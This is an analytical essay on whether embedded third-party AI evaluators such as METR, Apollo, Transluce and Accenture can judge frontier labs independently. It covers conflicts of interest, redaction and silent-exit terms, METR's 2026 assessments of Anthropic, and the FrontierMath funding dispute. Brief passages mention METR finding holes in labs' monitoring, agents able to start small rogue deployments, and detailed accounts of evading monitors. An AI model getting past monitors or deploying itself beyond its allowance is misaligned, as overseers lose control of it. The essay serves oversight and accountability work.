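METR can't watch everything at Anthropic, but an evaluator can find a serious fault without seeing everything. One METR employee found several holes in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and EconoTimes reported that METR placed six people at Anthropic in October. METR says in its *Updates* that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to grow. Still, a small team can say much more about the problems it finds than about those it doesn't. Hiring more people would also add capacity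 rather than independence, since a larger METR could have the same ties.

The third premise concerns money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units of text by which labs charge for using their models. Gyges says METR's tokens are worth millions of dollars and that an organisation accepting them isn't financially independent. The estimate is plausible, since the thieves who stole METR's access key in March used about $600,000 of one developer's credits in three weeks. However, METR can't spend tokens on salaries, and it needs access to models to test them, so tokens for an assessment are more like test material than a fee. The tokens it uses for other research and engineering look more like a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less work.

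Gyges also traces METR's donations back to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Gyges acknowledges that METR has mostly cut this tie, but says its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

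METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction, but that rule doesn't obviously cover a lab's investors. The $10 million is only about a seventh of what METR raised in those six months, and its other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, so it would probably survive losing one donor. The family and career connections damage the appearance of independence more than the amount of money does.

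The last premise is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges notes that companies cannot opt out of real regulation, and that METR's staff will know Anthropic can ask them to leave. Gyges ranks this objection last, but it is the hardest to answer because METR has no power to stay. Anthropic announced METR's access publicly, which gives METR some protection because expelling the team after a harsh report would look bad. The announcement is less protection against a lab that becomes slower to answer questions or doesn't renew an agreement.

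### METR's record

Gyges also calls METR "complicit" in what Gyges considers a lie, because it let Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors stand. This goes too far, since the comparison doesn't show that Amodei meant to deceive anyone. He cited banking as a precedent for placing supervisors among a company's employees, though he should have made clear that METR would lack bank supervisors' legal powers. METR had already disclaimed the role of auditor two years earlier. Nine days after Gyges's article, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was getting ahead of the science. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that labs don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. She was writing in a personal capacity, so a formal statement from METR would have answered Gyges more directly.

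METR's published work is a better test of its independence of judgement. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, while Anthropic believed they hadn't. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published either finding.

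On the other hand, METR agreed both times that the risk was low. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning but not the conclusion that mattered most to the company. METR may have been right, since its own tests supported that conclusion. To be convinced of METR's independence, a sceptic would need to see it tell a lab that an important model was too dangerous, and METR may not yet have tested a model that was.

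METR has also published flaws in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and its main competitor, OpenAI. This makes gross favouritism towards Anthropic less likely, although the two systems were different, so it isn't a controlled comparison. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI and contracted Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, to help lead the investigation.

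Gyges is right that METR can't check Anthropic in the way a regulator checks a bank. But an organisation without legal powers can still publish findings the lab dislikes, and METR has done so. Its criticisms are strong evidence because its ties to the labs would tend to discourage it from making them. Its reassurances deserve more scrutiny for the same reason.

### Accenture, Goodfire and Apollo

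Accenture has the staff and money that METR lacks, but it also does much more business with Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies have set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help customers adopt AI and to develop products for regulated industries, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Accenture, Anthropic to Jointly Develop Public Sector AI Offerings*. Anthropic says the partnership will cover areas including banking, medical research and public services. Accenture also advertises a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and has launched a cybersecurity platform with Anthropic.

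Suppose Accenture's evaluators found that Claude could not safely work as an agent in a government office. The finding could damage products their colleagues were selling to governments. Accenture might still publish it, since a cover-up could ruin its reputation, and it has enough other clients to survive a quarrel with Anthropic. The evaluation team belongs to Faculty, so Accenture could also keep the evaluators' pay and promotion separate from Claude sales. Even then, outsiders would have good reason to expect bias.

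Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its evaluations. This is a real benefit that a nonprofit might struggle to match. Financial auditors could once make a similar argument for selling consultancy to the companies they audited, but American law now restricts the other services they can offer those companies. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

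Goodfire raises a different problem because it began working at OpenAI after a reported takeover offer. An offer gives a lab no ownership, but an evaluator's owners may expect to make far more from a sale than from any assessment. They have a reason to please the lab under assessment if it is the likely buyer, while a competing buyer may give them a reason to judge the lab harshly or to learn things the competitor would value. An evaluator in this position should disclose the offer and ideally wait until any talks end before giving a verdict. The danger at OpenAI is smaller because Goodfire's work there is closer to contracting than to independent assessment.

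Apollo Research wants evaluators to earn a living from evaluation. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value. It refuses fees that depend on results, and separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a lab must stay out of that lab's evaluation.

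These rules deal well with equity and with crude attempts to buy a result, but they don't remove the incentive the Gujarat auditors had to get hired again. Apollo says its approach is to charge clients until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms. METR relies on donations instead, which makes an evaluator dependent on wealthy donors and might not support a sizeable industry. Charging the lab is defensible if nobody else will pay, but readers of a favourable report should know that the lab paid.

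Apollo also sells a monitoring product, and part of its work at OpenAI is to assess monitoring. If OpenAI were an important customer, Apollo would risk losing sales by criticising it. If OpenAI weren't a customer, Apollo could have the opposite bias, because a report that labs' own monitors were inadequate would be good advertising for its product. Apollo might also use what it learns about a lab's private system to improve that product. None of this makes Apollo's findings wrong, and its experience of building monitors should help it test those of the labs. The conflict is manageable if Apollo discloses which labs are its customers and publishes enough for others to check its criticism.

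### Moving between labs and evaluators

People who know how labs work often learned it by working at one. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing of frontier AI, in January 2026. A former insider may know which records to request and which explanations to doubt, but may also have friends at the lab, a grudge against it or shares in it. An evaluator can handle shares with a rule like Apollo's, which excludes anyone with a financial interest, but has to judge friendships and grudges for each assignment.

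Moves in the other direction, from evaluator to lab, may be a greater threat. An evaluator who hopes to join a lab next year has a reason to impress its managers now. Labs pay well and have the most advanced models, so many evaluators are probably tempted. A waiting period before evaluators can join the lab they assess would do more to reduce this bias than the kind that delays a move to a competitor, which only protects the lab's secrets. But it would also make the job less attractive in a field that already struggles to recruit, so a few months might be more realistic than several years.

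### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. The AI Evaluator Forum sets out five minimum conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

1. Evaluators should have full editorial control and should disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier labs should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
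2. Each lab should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with lab staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the lab's board, and the lab should be able to redact only certain kinds of sensitive information, within a time limit.
4. Labs should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and a source of money that will survive a harsh report.
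5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic appears to fail the first condition because of their joint products and Accenture's heavy use of Claude. The letter doesn't define "significant" business, but a joint business group very likely counts. The arrangement may also fail the fourth condition, since Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly and Accenture would need some assurance that a harsh report wouldn't end the funding.

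Goodfire would fail the first condition if a frontier lab bought it, but not if a lab only made an offer. Apollo would fail if a lab it assessed became a major customer for its monitoring product. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce fails the fifth condition because Transluce's access, by its own account, is not comparable to an employee's.

METR does much better at Anthropic. It takes no fee, has no apparent commercial business with the company and has nearly the same access as the internal risk team. The letter lets it keep its social ties as long as it discloses them and tries to limit their effect. Revocable access is a harder question. The letter gives lawsuits and funding as examples of retaliation but does not specifically mention losing access. A ban on retaliation ought to cover expelling evaluators over a critical report, but such a promise would be hard to enforce because the lab could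 always give a different reason.

The letter points to an earlier standard, AEF-1, as an example of conditions the field should write down and enforce. It cites early adoption by Transluce in a mental-health evaluation, by METR in its four-company risk report and by SecureBio in its principles. All three are evaluators, but the letter's conditions mostly require action from labs. An evaluator can adopt a standard by refusing work that doesn't meet it, but this puts pressure on a lab only if the lab can't easily find a less demanding evaluator.

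Some signatories could benefit from these conditions. Staff from METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed in a personal capacity, and a rule against other business would favour specialist groups like theirs over consultancies. The academics who signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less obvious reasons to favour one kind of evaluator. The rule is also reasonable given the evidence from credit ratings.

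The letter is weaker on how evaluators are chosen. A lab could meet all five conditions while choosing its own evaluators and paying them a flat fee, as long as they have some confidence that the money will continue. It could therefore invite only organisations that it expected to be lenient. In Gujarat, by contrast, the reformers took the choice of auditor away from the factory.

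## Who decides what is published

An independent evaluator may still be unable to publish what it finds at a lab. Nearly everything it sees there is confidential, and its contract with the lab determines how much it can publish. Some contracts let the lab block a report, while others let the lab remove passages or delay publication. The better ones also let the evaluator tell readers that something is missing.

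### The terms in the contract

Few outsiders get private access without signing a confidentiality agreement, a promise not to reveal what the lab shares. Such agreements can cover more than technical secrets, and METR's confidentiality levels also cover its relationships with labs, its policy work and its funding. At the strictest level, most METR staff don't know which developer's model their colleagues are testing, or when. This prevents careless leaks and limits what a dishonest employee could give away. It also means the public may not know an evaluation is happening, so nobody outside can ask what happened to it.

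A right of approval lets a lab read the finished report and block its publication. This is the strongest power a lab can have over a report, and it can have an effect even if the lab never uses it, because an evaluator that fears a refusal may soften its draft. Anthropic had this right in spring 2026 and, to its credit, still let METR publish its critical review that May. But readers see only the reports that labs approve, so a few harsh ones can't show how many others labs have blocked.

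A redaction right lets the lab remove particular information, and the evaluator can publish the rest. The contract may limit redactions to certain categories, such as security details, or allow the lab to remove anything that isn't already public. Readers may lose nothing if the lab removes the name of a training technique, but they have to take a conclusion on trust if the lab removes the only measurement behind it.

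Labs also redact their own risk reports, and an evaluator that sees both versions can tell readers how they differ. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its 2025 sabotage report. In its review of the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) described what Anthropic was removing for the public version. An evaluator may see the redacted evidence without endorsing its removal. For the May review, METR used non-public evidence but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of its report.

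If an evaluator finds a way around a lab's monitoring, delaying publication by a few weeks gives the lab time to close the gap before readers can exploit it. OpenAI can ask its four embedded assessors for such delays. A delay does more harm when the finding bears on an urgent decision, such as whether to release a model. If the delay has no end date, the lab can effectively block publication.

Silent exit is a lab's right to leave an assessment without anyone telling the public. The lab doesn't have to object to a particular sentence or give a reason, and the report on that lab is never published.

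The remaining term protects the evaluator's right to describe what the lab withheld. Apollo Research calls rights of this kind "meta-transparency". A weak form lets the evaluator say only that the lab made redactions, while a stronger form lets it say whether its conclusions depend on them and what sort of evidence is missing. Readers still don't see the evidence, but they know which conclusions they are taking on trust. The right also makes each redaction slightly embarrassing for the lab, which should discourage unnecessary ones.

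### How METR held back in its four-company report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shows how these terms work together. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before planned publication and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments, but did not ask for their approval. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

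No company could veto the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement because earlier arrangements had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. But each company could redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself, and could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information.

METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this judgement was subjective. Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not flag them individually. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. Readers therefore depend on METR's view of what was important.

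METR also voluntarily limited what it published. It said that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It offered silent exit partly for this reason, and it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

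One reader, commenting below METR's online summary, took this to mean that METR had dropped unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. That is a little unfair, because any careful author would cut a claim that was poorly supported and irrelevant. But it is unclear whether METR would have cut an equally weak claim that made a company look good. If it required more evidence for criticism than for praise, the report could favour the companies even if every sentence was true. Readers can't check this without knowing what METR left out.

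The lack of comparisons is more clearly harmful, because it makes it hard to find out which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards and gives that company less reason to improve. But four competitors might never have agreed to an exercise that ranked them.

METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations. Its candour makes this more believable, since an organisation that only wanted to protect its reputation would be unlikely to have volunteered so much material to its critics. But METR is judging the effect of its own incentives, which is difficult to do well. It said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants future assessments, by METR or anyone else, to have clearer standards for what labs must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

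### What silent exits conceal

Silent exits can mislead readers even when every published report is accurate. Suppose 100 labs agree to an assessment and 20 of them have a serious problem. Ten of those 20 leave silently when they realise what the evaluator will find. Four of the other 80 also leave, for unrelated reasons such as a shortage of staff.

| | Report published | Left silently | Total |
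|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| No serious problem | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Of the 86 published reports, 10 (about 12%) describe a serious problem. The true rate is 20%, so the published reports make the industry look much safer than it is.

Of the 14 labs that left, 10 (71%) had a serious problem. If the evaluator could announce each departure, a reader who had put the chance that a particular lab had a serious problem at 20% would raise it to 71% on learning that the lab had left. When labs leave silently, the reader can't distinguish them from labs that never took part.

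These numbers depend on labs with problems leaving far more often than sound labs (50% against 5%). If half of the sound labs also left, 40 of them would go, and 10 of the 50 departing labs would have a problem. That is 20%, the same rate as among all 100 labs. Readers could not use a lab's exit to judge whether it had a problem, and the published reports would show the correct rate. Nobody knows how often real labs leave or why, so the example shows how the distortion could arise but not how large it is.

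Making exits public could also deter labs from joining. Suppose the ten labs that would have left to hide a problem refuse to take part, because they know that leaving would give them away. Ninety labs join, the same four leave for innocent reasons, and the evaluator again publishes 86 reports, 10 of which describe a serious problem. Readers see the same misleading 12%. To correct it, they would also need to know which labs the evaluator invited and which refused.

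Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed in METR's exercise to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company started it and left. The right to leave can also affect a report even if no company uses it. A company that disliked its private report could have threatened to withdraw, and if it had withdrawn, METR would have lost weeks of work and part of its public report. METR therefore had a reason to be accommodating until the company had approved its disclosures.

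### METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic, and a review of the corresponding section of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the access METR had for this work. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain the figures. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

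Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said a rate 1.3 times or three times the earlier one would not have surprised it. It also thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase, roughly 80% by its subjective estimate.

Readers can see part of the evidence. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In METR's main analysis, this score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted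 the data about equally well.

An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly anything had changed. METR could rule this out more easily than someone with only the benchmark scores could, because its judgement also rested on evidence the public can't see.

Anthropic let METR publish some sensitive data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's chart includes scores for internal models. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He thinks the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. METR was more cautious, saying only that the internal models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

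Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In October, Anthropic had announced that it could not veto METR's reports and could require only narrow redactions. But METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment.

In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on the material Anthropic had removed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was difficult because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed the sensitive information. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

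According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. This may be the assessment's most important conclusion, because it concerns what happens next, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't tell whether METR had good evidence against a possible obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power, or merely saw no sign of one.

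METR's conclusions already take the redacted evidence into account, so readers who adjust them upwards because of the redactions would be counting that evidence twice. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that a stronger case lies behind the redactions. That is possible, but METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. This argument is better than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because if AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing ways to make it faster would add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over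 its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's access also exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

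Brinsa also reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's central estimate, but it was misleading because a reader told that a figure is "not yet" two could easily imagine 1.5. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so Anthropic couldn't have known whether the true figure was above or below 2. This mattered because METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

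Anthropic didn't present the public figure as certain. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that the company had become less confident in the assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer captured improvements in the models. Anthropic also had some reason to write "not yet" because it believed its estimate was probably too high.

Still, it's hard to see how the words "just below two" would have helped a competitor build a better model, since they give the size of an effect but not how Anthropic achieved it. Commercial secrecy is a much stronger reason to withhold training data and methods than to omit these words.

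METR's calculation came from a private document, so Anthropic could have redacted it, but did not. The public therefore learned about the gap about twelve weeks after the report came out, and might never have learned of it if no outsider had read the private version.

### A request from Parliament

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, gave much the same reason as McCandlish. She said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. She called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

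Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that labs were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is a good one, because Anthropic's stated objection is that competitors might learn from the material, which wouldn't happen if the committee kept it secret. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that a parliamentary committee has less practice than METR at protecting technical secrets. Committee members might also struggle to interpret data that specialists disagreed about, but they could ask the UK AI Security Institute for help. The Institute already works with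 Anthropic on the safety and security of its models.

The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would take away the company's power to decide who sees the evidence. Mowshowitz supports the idea, although he praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if there were no other way to get a report.

### What OpenAI's evaluators can publish

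Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, the lab can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Anthropic's control over METR's November assessment depended only on whether the information was already public, not on Anthropic's reason for a redaction. Apollo's rule protects criticism better in principle, but almost any criticism of an internal system contains some non-public detail, so OpenAI could often find another reason to object. Much then depends on what Apollo can say about a disputed redaction, and its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work should help.

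Apollo also needs formal attestation for what OpenAI's staff tell it. The rule is sensible because an engineer may be mistaken about a system that another team runs, and the company won't want a casual remark to appear in a report as established fact. An attested statement is also better evidence, because someone has taken responsibility for it.

Hearing casual remarks is one of the main benefits of working inside a lab. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor often fails at weekends. If OpenAI has to attest to this before Apollo can rely on it, OpenAI has some control over whether the public finds out. The engineer may also become more reluctant to mention such problems. Apollo could depend less on attestation by treating the remark as a lead and looking for the failures in OpenAI's monitoring records, as long as its access covers them.

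Transluce says that it has editorial control over its report, but that OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Under the same terms, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its pilot includes at least one such model, and Transluce could not publish the finding if that model turned out to be the most deceptive of the group.

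Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. This is a valuable protection because people with authority over the company will see what the public can't. But the committee is part of the organisation being assessed, so its review can't replace an outsider's. Transluce will also publish which of its requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

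| Assessment | What the lab can keep out | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company report | Any non-public information about itself; the whole assessment, if it leaves early | METR noted redactions that it considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
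| Apollo at OpenAI | Not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | The conditions and limits of the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Results on internal-only models; OpenAI can also request other redactions | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees also have confidentiality obligations. In October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers from its safety team. Sinkewicz (2026) writes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal the three were accused of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. TechCrunch identified the organisation as METR.

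CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and had broken "the trust essential to our work". The company also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI's is about how the researchers handled the information, while the Journal's is about who received it. Neither the accusation nor OpenAI's statement is enough to judge the dismissals fairly. If the researchers gave away trade secrets that had no bearing on safety, most companies would also have dismissed them. But if they told METR about a danger that OpenAI was hiding from it, OpenAI punished them for a kind of disclosure that outside evaluators badly need.

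Whatever the facts, the dismissals could make other employees more guarded. Outside investigators had spent part of that summer at OpenAI asking staff how its systems worked. After seeing three colleagues lose their jobs, employees may say as little as possible next time, even when the company has authorised the question. OpenAI could reduce this fear with a written rule about what staff can tell its assessors and a promise not to punish anyone who follows it. The company kept working with METR, one of the four assessors it announced the following month.

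### How much evidence should be public?

In September, six weeks before METR's redacted assessment appeared, Cotra argued for publishing the evidence. She thinks the science is too immature for outsiders to verify labs' safety claims. She wants them to concentrate instead on forming hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them, and publishing as much of the data as they can.

Cotra expects three benefits from this. One is that labs would learn from one another. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately, so their researchers read each other's public reports. Those reports rarely contain enough detail for anyone to copy a safety method and test it.

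Scientists outside the labs could also take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from faster progress than lab employees do. Cotra thinks they would strike a different balance between safety and speed.

Finally, requiring evaluators to publish their evidence and methods along with their verdicts would let other scientists spot careless or lenient work. When an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether it investigated well, and a lab can hire a lenient evaluator with little risk of exposure.

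Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR did not release the prompts or code from its Hugging Face investigation, for example. Her standard is that readers may have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. She thinks the Hugging Face report came close to meeting this standard, and that a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. METR's November assessment of Anthropic fell well short, as METR more or less admitted.

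One argument for confidentiality is that a detailed account of how agents get past a lab's monitors could help someone else's agents do the same. Another is that publication could speed up AI research. Cotra's first benefit depends on labs reading each other's reports to learn about monitoring, but they would also read them to learn about faster training. Her examples are mostly safety practices, such as monitoring and alignment training. It would be consistent to publish those in detail and still withhold the methods that make research faster.

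Confidentiality can also help evaluators get more access. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the expected performance of a future model, and it would probably have shared much less if METR had insisted on publishing it all. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a lab's systems and what the lab itself understands. Confidentiality may well help with that, but the public gains only a second organisation's word in addition to the lab's.

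The last of Cotra's benefits is the hardest to replace because the value of that second opinion depends on the evaluator. A lab could let a second team of evaluators, or a government institute, examine the same confidential evidence and publish its own conclusion. If the two teams disagreed, readers would at least know that the evidence was ambiguous. This would provide some check on the evaluators without helping competitors, but it wouldn't help the other labs, or the scientists who still couldn't see the data.

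Labs could also put time limits on their redactions. The field is moving fast, so a training method that gives a lab an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year or two. If Anthropic then released the measurements it withheld in November 2026, competitors would learn little, and outside scientists could check whether METR had interpreted them well.

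## Data suppliers and the measurement of their own customers

Some suppliers that sell test questions and training data to labs also publish scores for those labs' models. These suppliers often work under confidentiality terms like those that evaluators accept.

### Tests that can also train

The simplest product is a set of expert-written questions with answers that a program can check. In FrontierMath, the mathematics test that OpenAI funded, a model submits a short piece of Python code that returns the answer, often a whole number. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days.

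Suppliers also sell human ratings. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The lab trains a separate model to predict their choices, then trains its main model to give answers that the separate model rates highly. A safety test set might mix dangerous requests that a model should refuse with innocent ones that it should answer.

Automatically graded training tasks, often called environments, let a model practise through reinforcement learning. A task might consist of a broken program and checks that pass only when the model has fixed the fault.

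The same material, such as a mathematics problem, can be used to test a model or to train it. A lab can test the model by running it on the problem once and recording the result, or train it by running it a thousand times and rewarding the correct answers. An outsider who sees only the final score can't tell which the lab did.

A lab can also inflate its score on a test without training on it, by using the test to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a lab has 20 versions, each with a 20% chance of solving any one of 180 problems. Their scores will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points (the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 180). The best of the 20 scores will on average be almost 1.9 standard deviations too high, so the lab would report about 26% for a model that would solve only about 20% of new problems.

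A holdout set, meaning test questions that the supplier keeps from the lab, protects against both training and selection. Without one, a supplier that publishes its customer's scores is vouching for results the customer controls. The supplier also has a reason not to examine those results too closely, since its test becomes better known when a lab quotes it at a product launch.

### Who paid for FrontierMath, and who knew

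Epoch AI approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It had access to the problems and solutions, but would get only the problems for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore test its own models whenever it liked, while its competitors had to rely on Epoch to test theirs.

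Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so, which Epoch had requested before the announcement but received only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3 on 20 December. OpenAI's launch chart showed o3 solving 25.2% of the benchmark, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model, according to The Decoder. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

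More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to FrontierMath. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or work on them in online editors. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained about the arrangement in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractor argued that most contributors had expected that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test, and believed that even some people credited on the FrontierMath paper had not known who was paying.

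Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply, saying that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. In a fuller statement a few days later, Epoch took more of the blame, because the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that Epoch had disclosed the relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked.

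OpenAI's terms therefore explain why the public didn't know in November, but not why so many contributors didn't know that any AI company was involved. The contributors' complaint doesn't depend on whether OpenAI misused the problems. Some might have refused to work for an AI company, or asked for more money than they would from a nonprofit, and Epoch took that choice away by not telling them.

### A verbal promise and an unfinished holdout set

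Besiroglu also revealed that OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used its access for training anyway and had received no answer by publication. On LessWrong, several people urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor replied that this wouldn't be very reassuring, since nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had kept the promise. But a written promise would have exposed OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower showed that the company had broken it.

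A lab that promises not to train on a benchmark's problems could still use them to choose between versions of a model. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3". According to statements collected by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had frozen the training data, and looked at o3's results only after it had picked the version to announce. If so, OpenAI neither trained o3 on the problems nor used them to choose a version. The account is plausible, because Epoch had begun collecting problems only a few months before the launch. But outsiders have only OpenAI's statements to rely on, and the account doesn't cover later models, which OpenAI developed when it already had the problems.

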